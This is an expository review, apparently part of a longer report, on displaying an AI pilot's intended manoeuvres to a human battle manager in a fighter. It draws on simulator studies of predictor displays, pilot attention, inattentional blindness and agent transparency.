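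A four-second preview may also be too short for a busy pilot. If she needs two seconds to respond, she has to look at the display every two seconds, which a battle manager is unlikely to keep up. An eight-second preview would let her look away for six seconds, but by the end of it the opponent's predicted position could be wrong by more than a kilometre.

### What the pilot still has to work out

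Once the computer has a path, designers can present it in several ways, and each leaves the pilot a different piece of work.

| Format | What the pilot gets | What she still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight-path line | A curve from the aircraft's symbol to its position a few seconds ahead | How many g the turn will pull and, on a flat map, whether the aircraft will climb or dive |
| Tunnel, or pathway in the sky | A row of frames along the path, drawn in perspective | How soon the aircraft will reach each frame |
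| Ghost aircraft | A small aircraft flying the path a fixed time ahead, with its bank and pitch | What happens between now and then |
| Side-view profile | Height plotted against distance | Any turn to the left or right |
| Named manoeuvre | Text or speech such as "break left" | Where the manoeuvre will leave the aircraft, and how tight it will be |
| Touch | A push or vibration, perhaps on the side of the coming turn | Almost everything except the direction and the fact that something is about to happen |

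A side view like the Boeing 787's would be a poor choice for a turning fight. Speaking the manoeuvre's name leaves the pilot's eyes free, but if the name takes a second to say, it uses up a quarter of a four-second preview. A learned agent may also fly manoeuvres that have no name.

None of the pictures shows everything about a manoeuvre. A path line would have shown the crew on Wang's flight that they were about to go left and down, but not that they were about to feel negative g.

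Airline pilots flying by hand usually follow a flight director, according to the University of Liverpool's *Prospective Sky Guides (Fixed Wing Aircraft)*. If its bars move left, the pilot rolls left until they return to the centre. Prinzel, Arthur and colleagues object in *Pathway concepts experiment for head-down synthetic vision displays* that such a display shows only an error or a command, so the pilot has to keep making corrections. A pathway also shows the limits she may fly within, so she can see a turn coming and ignore a small, harmless error.

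The difference is greater for someone who is only supervising. A command is nearly useless to her, since the software has already obeyed it by the time she looks. She needs the preview and something to compare it with. Designers could provide both by using a tunnel to mark where the aircraft may safely go and drawing the agent's intended path as a line inside it. She would then only need to check whether the line leaves the tunnel. Fighters' automatic ground-collision systems have symbols for one such limit, the ground. A tunnel drawn around the agent's own path would not give her this check, because the aircraft would always be in the middle of it, even if the path led into a hillside.

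### Simulator results

Kreifeldt and Wempe tested their 30-second line on six airline pilots who had never used a predictor before. Each flew a 180-degree procedure turn at constant height in a simulated four-seat aircraft, with and without the line, in three strengths of crosswind. The results leave out one pilot, who made some extremely large errors without the predictor but showed the same trend as the other five. The figures below are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large deviations.

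| Crosswind, as a share of airspeed | Sideways error with the line | Sideways error without it | Height error with the line | Height error without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 149 ft | 286 ft | 14.0 ft | 18.4 ft |
| 10% | 150 ft | 301 ft | 14.9 ft | 22.6 ft |
| 20% | 143 ft | 343 ft | 13.9 ft | 28.8 ft |

With the line, the wind made almost no difference to the sideways error. Without it, the pilots had to estimate the drift themselves, and they did worse as the wind rose. They also held height better with the line, clearly so in the strongest wind, although the line gave no information about height. Kreifeldt and Wempe offer two explanations: the pilots had more attention left for the height display, and they made fewer sideways corrections that could disturb the height. If the explanation about attention is right, a good predictor can free some of a pilot's attention for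 another task, and a battle manager needs that spare attention.

That aircraft turned at about 3 degrees a second, so the 30-second line covered about 90 degrees of turn. The fighter in the example above turns 90 degrees in 7.5 seconds.

Three decades later, NASA's Langley Research Center tested tunnels and ghost aircraft on a harder task. Prinzel and colleagues had eight Boeing 757 captains fly a curved approach to Reno in simulated bad weather, using a head-down display (a screen on the instrument panel). They compared four tunnels with no tunnel. One tunnel was a chain of complete boxes, and another showed only the corners of each box, to reduce clutter. In a "dynamic" version, the corners grew longer as the aircraft strayed from the path. The captains rated their workload after each run, and the average was 4.2 without a tunnel, 3.2 with the plain corners and 2.4 with the growing ones.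 Their ratings of their own situation awareness rose from 3.4 without a tunnel to 7.5 with the growing corners.

In *Pathway design effects on synthetic vision head-up displays*, the same team (Kramer, Prinzel and colleagues) repeated the work on a head-up display with nine pilots, who each flew 15 runs. This time they found no significant difference in how accurately the pilots flew with and without a tunnel. The average sideways error was 88 feet without a tunnel and between 56 and 70 feet with one, but with so few pilots this difference could be chance. When the pilots compared the displays directly at the end, they judged that the tunnels gave them less work and better awareness. However, their workload ratings after each run did not differ significantly (3.0 without a tunnel and 2.8 or 2.9 with one).

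Both experiments also compared symbols that marked a point on the path 30 seconds ahead. On the head-up display, the symbol was either a ghost aircraft or a "tadpole", a ball with a tail that leans towards the coming turn. On curved stretches the pilots gave the ghost 6.2 out of 7 for awareness of the future path and the tadpole 5.0. The ghost is easy to interpret because it is shown already banking. But when the pilots rated how well they could anticipate changes of path, they gave 5.2 without a tunnel and about 6 with one, whichever symbol they had.

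These results favour pictures over codes, but all the pilots were flying by hand. The tunnel showed where the pilot should go, and the main measurements were how closely she followed it and how hard that felt. Nobody tested whether a pilot watching software fly would spot a bad manoeuvre sooner with a tunnel or a ghost. The awareness ratings are more relevant to that question than the path errors, but a pilot can rate her awareness highly and still miss something.

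*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, which Glenn Taylor (2022) presented for the software company SoarTech, describes the closest design to a preview of manoeuvres in a dogfight. In its virtual-reality test cockpit, software flew the dogfight while the pilot did other tasks and could take over at any time. An indicator moved around the edge of the pilot's view to show the direction and strength of a manoeuvre "some number of seconds in the future". Tones accompanied the indicator, and a voice warned the pilot if the predicted g passed a threshold, so the design covered g, which a path line leaves out.

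The indicator was not fully working when pilots evaluated the system, so there is no result for it. The team expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where the pilot feels the g-forces. Pilots found another symbol useful, which showed whether the software classified the fight as offensive, neutral or defensive, though some wanted it displayed only when they were on the defensive.

### Drawing a forecast that may be wrong

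Taylor's team also found that the AI pilot's plan kept changing, because the software reassessed the fight often several times within a second. Taylor concluded that designers must slow the changes to a speed people can follow. Different AI pilots also supplied different data, so a display that worked with one might have received no look-ahead information from another.

Averaging the forecast over half a second keeps the line steady, but it makes the display half a second late when the agent switches from a left turn to a right one. Averaging can also produce a path that the agent will not fly. Suppose the agent will go left if the opponent climbs and right if the opponent dives, and the two are equally likely. The average of the two forecasts is a line straight ahead.

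It is safer to run the loop several times with different assumed opponents and see how far the paths agree. They will nearly coincide for the first second or so, because the aircraft cannot change its motion instantly. After that they may diverge. A designer could draw all the paths, a widening band, or a single line that stops where the paths separate. The single line puts the least on the screen, and its changing length would show the pilot how far ahead the forecast is useful. But she might think a short line means a short manoeuvre. A pilot used to NASA's plain-corner tunnel might also not take a fading line as a sign of uncertainty, because the tunnel faded out completely three nautical miles ahead to reduce clutter.

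Such a warning could also come from the agent's own scores for its options. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the reward for the action that a simulated fighter agent chose with the rewards for its alternatives, averaged over 1,000 simulated episodes. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned a higher average reward than any other action would have. These averages help engineers check how the agent usually behaves, but they cannot show what it will do next. A live comparison might be more useful in the cockpit. If two manoeuvres have almost the same expected reward, a small move by the opponent could make the agent switch from one to the other, so the display could draw both.

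### Panel, glass or visor

The intended manoeuvre could be shown on the instrument panel's battle map, which the pilot already looks at, as a short curve ahead of her own aircraft's symbol. This would take up little space, but the map is flat, so she would need a second cue for a climb or a dive. She would also have to look down to see the curve if she was looking outside. Beeftink, Borst and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, point out that perspective flight-path displays increase the time pilots spend looking down. To counter this, they built an interface that gives cues through touch and tested it on 12 participants, who flew with a tunnel display while watching for figures that appeared in the view outside. In a fighter, the pilot would have to feel such cues despite the pressure of a 5 g turn.

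On a head-up display, symbols can be conformal, meaning that each one lies over the real place it refers to. Kramer and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Snow and French compared a conformal pathway with traditional military head-up symbols. Pilots flew more accurately with the pathway and had a lower workload. But a vivid pathway can also hold a pilot's attention so firmly that she misses other events, a risk known as attentional tunnelling.

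A head-up display is too small for hard turns. The one in Kramer's simulator covered 22 degrees vertically and 28 horizontally. In a level turn, the direction to the aircraft's future position differs from its present direction of flight by half the angle it turns through, so after four seconds of the 5 g turn the difference is about 24 degrees. Because the fighter is banked at nearly 80 degrees, the path rises towards the top of the display, which is only 11 degrees from the centre. If the present direction of flight is at the centre, a conformal line would run off the display after about two seconds, and the pilot would not see the second half of a four-second preview.

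A helmet-mounted display removes that limit because it moves with the pilot's head. She could look up through the canopy, into the turn, and see the end of the line in its true place. A conformal line would be out of view if she looked elsewhere, so the display also needs a symbol that stays on the visor wherever she looks, as Taylor's manoeuvre indicator did. The visor in his test cockpit already showed speed, height, heading, markers for other aircraft and a ring indicating whether the software was flying, and he noted that little room was left.

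Designers of combat cockpits have long wanted displays that show what will happen next. The preface to AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of a NATO research symposium, calls for anticipatory displays and for trend information about both the current decision and its alternatives. In the same volume, Irving Statler of NASA writes that a display presents only data, and that good timing and format do not guarantee that the pilot has enough information to decide correctly. He notes that few of the advanced displays described at a similar meeting in 1982 had reached cockpits ten years later.

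Helmet displays may be getting larger. In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled a prototype helmet called Project Intuity at the Farnborough Airshow. According to Military Times, the company claims that the visor has twice the display area of current helmet systems and that the larger picture will reduce the need to look down at the instruments. The prototype also tracks the pilot's head and plays sounds that seem to come from a particular direction, which designers could use to announce a turn. No published trials support BAE's claims, and the company has not said when the technology might enter service. BAE designed the helmet for pilots who command fleets of drones, so the drones' symbols would compete with the display of an intended manoeuvre for the extra space.

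## How much can a pilot take in while doing another task?

A larger visor can show more symbols, but the pilot still can't look at them all at once. A battle manager has to check the forward look in between reading a map, remembering a list of targets and deciding which aircraft should attack them.

### Eyes, memory and decisions

Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. To read a map, a pilot moves her eyes from spot to spot and takes in detail only during the pauses, called fixations. She can notice a flash in the corner of her eye, but she has to look straight at a curved line to judge how tightly it bends.

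Fighter pilots' fixations get longer as an attack develops. Li, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Pilots' Attention Distributions Between Chasing a Moving Target and a Stationary Target*, put head-mounted eye trackers on 37 F-16 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' fixations lasted 0.61 seconds on average while they searched for an evading aircraft, 0.70 seconds as they aimed and 0.94 seconds as they locked on to fire. Against a fixed target on the ground, the figures were 0.33, 0.46 and 0.58 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest that the pilots had to keep watching the moving target to keep track of its path. If a battle manager's fixations lengthen in the same way, she will find it hardest to look away at the most urgent moments.

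Working memory, which holds information for immediate use, is also small. The psychologist Nelson Cowan's widely used estimate is that it holds about four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. A pilot who is assigning four targets may have no room left for "left, six g, in two seconds". If the forecast is a line on a screen, she can look at it again, but if it is spoken, she has to remember it. In either case, what she remembers of a four-second forecast is out of date four seconds later.

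Decisions cause a different kind of delay. When psychologists give people two signals in quick succession, each needing its own response, the second response comes late. Harold Pashler, who reviewed these experiments in the 1990s, explained the delay as a bottleneck. People can perceive the second signal while they are still choosing a response to the first, but they cannot start choosing the second response until they have finished. On this account, the extra wait is

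*W* = (*p*₁ + *c*₁) − (*d* + *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the times needed to perceive the two signals, *c*₁ is the time needed to choose the first response, and *d* is the gap between the signals. If the result is negative, there is no wait.

With simple key presses, the wait is usually a few tenths of a second, and practice shortens it. A battle manager's choices take longer. Suppose she perceives a radio request in 0.3 seconds and needs 2 seconds to choose which aircraft should answer it, so she finishes choosing 2.3 seconds after the request arrives. The forward look changes 0.2 seconds after the request arrives, and she takes 0.3 seconds to perceive the change, so she has perceived it by 0.5 seconds. She then waits 1.8 seconds, nearly half of a four-second preview, before she can begin to judge the new manoeuvre. A fighter in the 5 g turn described earlier would change direction by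 about 21 degrees in that time.

### A spoken turn or a drawn one

Some pairs of tasks are easier to combine than others. Most people can listen to the news while driving, but they cannot read it. Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers behind the 747 eye-tracking study, explains such differences with his multiple resource theory. In this theory, attention comes from several partly separate supplies, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. Wickens separates the supplies in four ways:

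- Perceiving and thinking use one supply, and carrying out a response uses another.
- Spatial information, such as a path, uses a different supply from words.
- Seeing uses a different supply from hearing.
- Within vision, reading detail (focal vision) uses a different supply from sensing movement and orientation, mostly at the edge of view (ambient vision).

While the battle manager studies her map, a drawn forward look competes with it in all four ways, because both require her to perceive spatial detail with focal vision. The spoken words "break left" compete with the map much less. While she listens to the radio, the theory predicts that the spoken words will interfere more than the drawing, because she has to hear and understand two voices at once. She may switch between map and radio every few seconds, so the theory doesn't favour either format for the whole flight. It does favour a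 moving cue at the edge of view, like the one in Taylor's virtual-reality cockpit, because she needs little ambient vision for either the map or the radio.

Wickens, Goh and colleagues tested part of this in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology* (2003). Twelve instrument-rated pilots flew a simulator while receiving traffic information and flight instructions by voice, on a display, or both. Pilots performed slightly worse with the display than with voice because they had to look down at it. Using both gave no added benefit. This supports using speech for short messages when a pilot's eyes are busy, but the shape of a turn is harder to put into words than a heading or an altitude.

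The psychologist David Navon objected in 1984 that the idea of resources might explain nothing. If two tasks interfere unexpectedly, a theorist can always claim that they share a resource nobody had listed. Wickens's version is less open to this objection because he fixes the four divisions in advance, so an experiment can contradict them.

The decision bottleneck is a more practical problem for the theory. A pilot who hears a spoken warning still has to decide what to do about it, and she may already be making another decision. David Strayer and his colleagues found that drivers talking on hands-free phones missed more of what was in front of them, even though holding a conversation and watching the road use different senses.

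The content of two messages can also matter more than the senses they use. A pilot who hears "left" while she is telling another aircraft to turn right may mix up the directions. Speech can also interrupt her while she is thinking about the map, because the software controls when it starts, whereas she can look at a drawn line when she is ready. The theory is therefore more useful for comparing two formats alongside a known task than for estimating how much a pilot can handle in total.

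### Where the pilot will look

If the forward look is a drawing, it helps only if the pilot looks at it. Wickens and his colleagues developed a model called SEEV to predict how people divide their looking among several areas. Its equation is

*P*(*A*) = *sS* − *efEF* + *exEX* + *vV*

*P*(*A*) stands for the chance that the pilot will look at area *A*. The other capital letters describe the area:

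- *S* is salience, or how strongly the area catches the eye. A flashing symbol is more salient than a steady one.
- *EF* is the effort of looking there, such as having to turn the head.
- *EX* is expectancy, or how often the pilot expects to find new information there.
- *V* is value, or how much that information matters to her tasks.

The lower-case letters are weights that set how much each factor counts.

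As a rough example, suppose a forward look is beside the battle map. Each factor gets a made-up score from 0 to 3, and all the weights are 1. The map scores 1 for salience, 0 for effort because the pilot is already looking at it, and 3 each for expectancy and value, for a total of 7. Each area's share of the pilot's glances is its total divided by the sum of the two totals.

| Forward look | *S* | *EF* | *EX* | *V* | Total | Share of looks |
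| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Lower on the panel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 22% |
| Beside the map, after a long period without surprises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 22% |
| Beside the map, with a flashing symbol | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 42% |

Moving the display lower reduces how often the pilot looks at it by as much as a long period without surprises does. Flashing restores those looks, but it would do so even if the manoeuvre were harmless. A forecast line that jitters as the software recalculates would also draw the pilot's eyes without providing new information. Ideally, only expectancy and value would guide where the pilot looks, so designers should make the most useful information both easy to reach and easy to notice.

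Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, gives a version of the equation that multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding them. The difference matters for rare dangers. If a pilot thinks the AI pilot will never fly towards the ground, her expectancy is zero, so multiplying would cancel the effect of a warning's high value. With addition, that value would still draw some looks.

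Wickens, Goh and colleagues fitted an expectancy-and-value version of the model to the pilots' scanning in their 2003 experiments. It accounted for 94% of the variation in the first set of data and 90% in a second experiment. These figures describe how pilots divided their looking on average, so a designer cannot use them to predict whether one pilot will be looking at the display during the two seconds when it matters.

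Pilots can also look at something without noticing that it is wrong, as the 747 pilots did when they looked at false mode codes and accepted them. An extended model, N-SEEV, also estimates how many eye movements a pilot makes before looking at a new signal. Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2009) report in *N-SEEV* that the model's predictions closely matched pilots' actual scanning and noticing times in preliminary tests.

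*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) then compared the model with data on how often pilots missed unexpected events in cockpit simulators. The correlation between predicted and actual miss rates was 0.73, so the model accounted for about half of the variation. Its predictions for all six conditions were within 14% of the actual rates, and four were within 7%. This accuracy might be enough to rule out a very poor layout, but not to choose between two reasonable ones.

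Automation changes where pilots look in the direction SEEV would predict. Jarvis recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews on simulated arrivals into London Heathrow. The pilot flying by hand looked at the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, for an average of 213 out of 375 seconds, or 57% of the time. With the autopilot on, this fell to 48 seconds, or 13%, while time on the navigation display rose from 18 to 53 seconds. Information about the bank angle was worth less to pilots once they no longer had to control it.

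The monitoring pilot also spent less time looking at the attitude display when the autopilot was on. The two pilots then looked at it for similar amounts of time, so neither made up for the other's reduced attention. Adding a second person to an AI-flown fighter might not help much if both people end up looking at the same map.

### A budget for looking

Designers can calculate how much of a pilot's visual time it would take to check a forecast of the AI pilot's actions. If each look takes *C* seconds, including the eye movements there and back, and the pilot looks every *G* seconds, checking takes *C*/*G* of her visual time. If a look takes 1.6 seconds, looking every 4 seconds takes 40% of her visual time. Looking every 10 seconds takes only 16%, but a four-second forecast then covers only 4 of every 10 seconds.

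*Pilots' Visual Scan Patterns and Attention Distribution* (Yu and Li, 2016) provides measured times to replace the assumed 1.6 seconds. In a simulator, 30 mission-ready fighter pilots chased an evading aircraft. Before firing, they had to check a weapons safety switch inside the cockpit and then find the target again. Pilots with at least 550 flying hours looked at the switch for 0.61 seconds and took another 0.40 seconds to get back to the target. Less experienced pilots looked at the switch for 0.39 seconds and took another 1.19 seconds.

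Eye movements in that phase lasted about 0.2 seconds on average. Adding that for the movement to the switch gives a total of about 1.2 seconds for the experienced pilots and 1.8 for the others. A curved path probably takes longer to read than a switch, but a map stays in one place, so finding it again should be easier than finding an evading aircraft.

| Time between looks | Visual time used at 1.2 s a look | At the assumed 1.6 s | At 1.8 s | What a four-second forecast leaves |
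| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 60% | 80% | 90% | At least 2 s to respond |
| 4 s | 30% | 40% | 45% | No gap, but possibly no time to respond |
| 6 s | 20% | 27% | 30% | 2 s in every 6 uncovered |
| 10 s | 12% | 16% | 18% | 6 s in every 10 uncovered |

With a four-second forecast, a pilot would have to spend 60% of her visual time looking at it to be sure of stopping a manoeuvre in time, even if she were as fast as the experienced pilots. She would have only 0.8 seconds for the map between looks, barely enough for one or two fixations. An eight-second forecast would take only 20 to 30% of her visual time, but it is less reliable.

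Airline pilots spend much less time than this on instruments that the automation is using on their behalf. The 747 pilots spent 2.5% of their time on the flight mode annunciator, and Jarvis's 737 pilots spent 13% on the attitude display with the autopilot on. A battle manager might look more often because a fighter manoeuvres more violently, but 40% of her visual time is a lot for a design to require.

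The calculation also assumes that the pilot looks at regular intervals. Pilots look in bursts, so an average of one look every four seconds could include a twelve-second gap. The longest gaps are likely to come when the map is busiest.

### What pilots failed to see

A display can improve a pilot's flying and still make her miss something else. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (1980), by Fischer, Haines and Price, eight airline pilots flew simulated Boeing 727 approaches in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear (sudden changes in the wind). Each flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. The pilots followed the approach path more accurately with the head-up display. But when an unexpected obstacle appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display, compared with 1.75 seconds with conventional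 instruments. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the head-up display.

The obstacle was directly ahead of the pilots, in the same part of the view as the symbols. Putting a display in front of the outside world saves an eye movement, but it does not make the pilot attend to both. If a visor showed the AI pilot's intended path as a line, a human pilot could likewise follow the line closely and miss an aircraft behind it.

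Eight pilots are too few to settle the matter, and Fischer, Haines and Price did not test the difference statistically. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, including aircraft on the runway, radio towers near the flight path and warning lights in the cockpit. Pilots missed 36% of events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. This difference was statistically reliable, but much smaller than the eight-pilot experiment might suggest. A head-up display made no significant difference for events inside the cockpit.

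In the pooled data, pilots missed half of the events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, but only 23% when they had already experienced one. Some of that difference may come from the displays, because many of the first-surprise studies included a "highway in the sky", a tunnel display that drew the pilots' eyes down to the panel. For events inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% whether or not there had been an earlier surprise. So if a forward look is shown on the instrument panel, seeing the AI pilot do one strange thing may not make the pilot any better at noticing the next sign of trouble there.

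Vivid displays can make pilots miss more events through attentional tunnelling. Wickens and Alexander (2009), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management in Synthetic Vision Displays*, apply the term to explanations and goals as well as displays. Summarising the research behind that paper, Wickens and colleagues report that pilots in simulators at NASA and the University of Illinois missed events that blocked or endangered their flight path often enough to cause concern. The pilots missed more when a compelling three-dimensional display in the cockpit attracted their attention.

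The risk with a forward look depends on what the pilot is doing. The pilots in those experiments had to fly along the tunnel, so they had a reason to keep watching it. A battle manager has no such reason, so she is more likely to become absorbed in her map and forget the forward look. Making the intended path more vivid could correct this, or it could make her fixate on the forward look and neglect the map.

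Fighter pilots also miss things while absorbed in a chase. Yu and Li turned on a generator warning light as their pilots were locking on to the target. Ten of the 15 experienced pilots called out the fault and pressed the master caution light, but only three of the 15 less experienced pilots did. The researchers counted only pilots who responded, so some of the others may have seen the light and decided to finish the attack first.

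A newer experiment with a runway obstacle suggests that a pilot who is not flying would do no better, so too much work may not explain these failures. In *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (2021), Kennedy analysed data on 60 people, who were not pilots, in a simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. A third of them flew the aircraft by hand, a third steered while the software controlled the speed, and a third only watched the automation and reported any deviation. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway.

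| Role | Workload rating (0–100) | Missed the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watched the automation | 25 | 12 of 20 |
| Steered, with automatic speed | 35 | 4 of 20 |
| Flew by hand | 40 | 8 of 20 |

The people who only watched had the least to do, but they missed the truck most often. The difference was statistically significant when compared with people who steered, but not with people who flew by hand. Kennedy also found that people with larger pupils, a sign of greater mental effort, were more likely to see the truck. The people who only watched may have let their minds wander.

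This is the closest evidence here to the situation of someone whose aircraft is flown by software, though it comes from untrained people on a single calm approach. When it comes to flying, a battle manager is more like the people who watched than those who steered, and her attention can drift to her other work.

### An alarm that pilots did not hear

An alarm can reach a pilot wherever she is looking, but she may still miss it when she is busy with another task. Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, sounded a landing-gear alarm while pilots were landing a simulated aircraft in wind shear. Eleven of the 28 pilots neither reported the alarm nor responded to it properly.

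Researchers call this inattentional deafness. The alarm was loud enough to hear, but the pilots were too absorbed in the landing to notice it. Members of the same research group later found that pilots also missed sounds in a real light aircraft. These results show that a visual task can stop a pilot from noticing a sound, even if the sound interferes little with the visual task, as designers would expect from multiple resource theory.

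A spoken announcement of the AI pilot's next move may not fail as often as the alarm did. An alarm that a pilot hears once in an experiment is unexpected, whereas she might hear "break left" dozens of times in a fight. But she may learn to ignore such frequent messages. The voice could also start during a radio call, which she might consider more important.

### Under high g, with software flying

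Nearly all these results come from simulators on the ground. At 5 g, a 7-kilogram head and helmet feel as heavy as 35 kilograms. Turning to look at a display is then slow and tiring and can injure the neck, so the effort term in SEEV should rise sharply. High g also pulls blood away from the eyes and can dim vision, starting at the edges. A cue at the edge of the visor could therefore fade during the turn it was meant to signal. Pilots tense their muscles and breathe in short bursts to stay conscious, which takes effort and makes talking difficult.

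A pilot who flies a hard turn herself knows when it will start and can brace her head against the seat beforehand. When software flies the turn, she depends on the intent display to warn her. None of the studies above measured how well people can read a display just after a turn they did not choose has pushed their heads down.

A pilot who doesn't have to fly should have some capacity to spare, and an experiment in a real jet suggests the amount could be large. Hoke, Reuter and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual-Cognitive & Physiological Assessment of Training Effectiveness*, asked ten private pilots, who had practised at home, to track four of eight balls moving on a screen. The speed at which they could follow the balls fell by about 97% when they were also flying, and it was lower in the air than in the same cockpit on the ground. They also flew less accurately while doing the task. Hoke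 and colleagues think the pilots had stopped tracking the balls, which were barely moving by then, and were remembering where they had been.

The size of that drop partly reflects the pilots and the equipment. The pilots had only 100 to 300 flying hours, and some had trouble with the touchscreen. An experienced fighter pilot would probably lose less capacity. The steepest turn they were assigned was at 45 degrees of bank, which produces only about 1.4 g in level flight. One of the researchers had founded the company behind the tracking task. The experiment did not test the same pilots as passengers, so it cannot show how much of the lost capacity they would regain if software flew the aircraft.

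Asking pilots how busy they feel would not alone fill this gap. In the same experiment, a workload estimate based on heart signals was consistently higher than the pilots' own ratings. Hoke and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have misjudged how well they were coping, or that choosing a rating was too much for them.

It is becoming possible to record pilots' physical responses during harder manoeuvres. *Measuring Pilot Physiology During In-Flight Training and Implications for Real-Time Monitoring* (Yue, Andres and colleagues, 2025) reports brain recordings of acceptable quality from pilots during extreme manoeuvres. The team has yet to establish how useful such recordings are for judging a pilot's state or performance. A simpler experiment would be to give a pilot a map task in the back of an AI-flown jet, change the display of what the AI will do next at unexpected moments during hard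 turns, and count how many changes the pilot reports.

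## Does it help to explain more?

A pilot who has only a second or two to check on the AI pilot can find out what the aircraft will do next, or why, but probably not both. Designers often favour explanations because they expect people to supervise a machine better once they understand it. Experiments support this expectation for some tasks, but most of those tasks are slower than air combat.

### Three levels of transparency

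*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), written by Chen, Procci and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a common way of sorting explanations. It divides what a display can tell an operator about an agent into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The messages below are invented, and all describe the same left turn.

| Level | What the pilot learns | Example |
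| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the agent is doing, its goal and the action it proposes | "Breaking left at 5 g" |
| 2 | Why, including the limits it has to work within | "Missile behind left wing; wingman blocks a right turn" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "In 4 seconds, 50 degrees further left, same height; likely to evade" |

A preview of what the aircraft will do next belongs mainly at level 3, because it shows where the aircraft will end up. It overlaps with level 1, where Chen and colleagues place the agent's intentions and proposed actions. A curved line ahead of the aircraft gives the pilot some information from both levels, but not the reason for the turn.

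The three messages total 26 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, they take 6.5 seconds to read, so a four-second preview would end before the pilot finished. Symbols are quicker to read, and the curved line could replace most of the level 3 message, while a missile symbol could replace half of the level 2 message.

The pilot may not need all three levels. In Endsley's scheme each level depends on the one below it, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, though they argue this from their model and did not test it. In a dogfight, that would favour showing the pilot what the AI will do next and the expected outcome, without the reasons.

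They also expected workload to rise with the amount of information, since the operator has more to read. Software can offset some of this by doing a calculation she would otherwise do herself. A forward look saves her from estimating the path from the bank angle, speed and g. A written reason may only add reading, unless she was already trying to work it out.

Chen and colleagues did not expect more transparency always to increase trust, because people should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. If a display only makes a pilot more trusting, she will interrupt fewer good manoeuvres but also let more bad ones continue, so an experiment has to count both kinds of mistake.

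The agent's confidence can be the hardest thing to convey. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure to a fifth. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics instead of bare percentages. They also advise describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. "70% likely to evade" and "30% likely to be hit" mean the same thing, but a pilot might disengage after reading one and not the other. The positive wording might keep her from taking over rashly, but it might also make her too willing to let a poor manoeuvre continue.

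### Choosing plans for drones

Some of the best evidence that explaining more helps comes from mission planning. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

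The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted its first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to notice when the agent's plan conflicted with something else they knew.

Their performance, trust in the agent and ratings of its usability all rose as transparency increased. Their response times did not increase, and neither did their workload, on either ratings or objective measures. Given how often the agent was wrong, higher trust alone would not show that transparency helped, but together with better performance it suggests that the extra information helped people decide when to accept the agent's advice.

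Like Mercado's participants, a battle manager may have information that the AI lacks. She may know that headquarters wants an enemy aircraft followed and not shot down, while the AI pilot has data showing only that the aircraft is in range. If the display shows the AI pilot's goal, she can spot the conflict. But Mercado's participants chose a plan before anything moved, and the published summary mentions no other task competing for their attention.

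*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports similar results from two studies of displays built on Chen's three levels. Operators performed better with more transparency, without necessarily having a higher workload. Their trust also increased, but only up to a point, and telling them about the agent's uncertainty did not raise it further. Designers should hope for this result, because learning that an agent is unsure gives operators no reason to trust it more.

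### Reasons that made people careless

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes when there might be trouble ahead, and participants accepted or rejected them. They also received messages from a commander and had to look for targets, so they were busier than someone who only had to choose a plan.

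The researchers studied complacency, such as accepting a bad suggestion without checking it properly. They showed different groups different amounts of the agent's reasoning. In the first experiment, participants had information about possible events on their current route but none about the alternative route. Those who could see the agent's reasons were less complacent. But when the researchers added ambiguous information, complacency returned, performance fell and people's trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

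In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Access to the agent's reasons now made little difference to complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. Individual differences mattered more. The ambiguous information again seemed harmful, as people decided faster and performed worse. They may have stopped trying to interpret it and gone along with the agent.

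A cockpit display could easily cause the same problem. Suppose it labels a left break turn "confidence 0.62". The pilot may not know whether 0.62 is normal for a sound manoeuvre or a reason to take over, and she has no time to find out. The number is useful only if she has learned how to respond to it. A forecast line that stops where the prediction becomes unreliable would be easier to act on.

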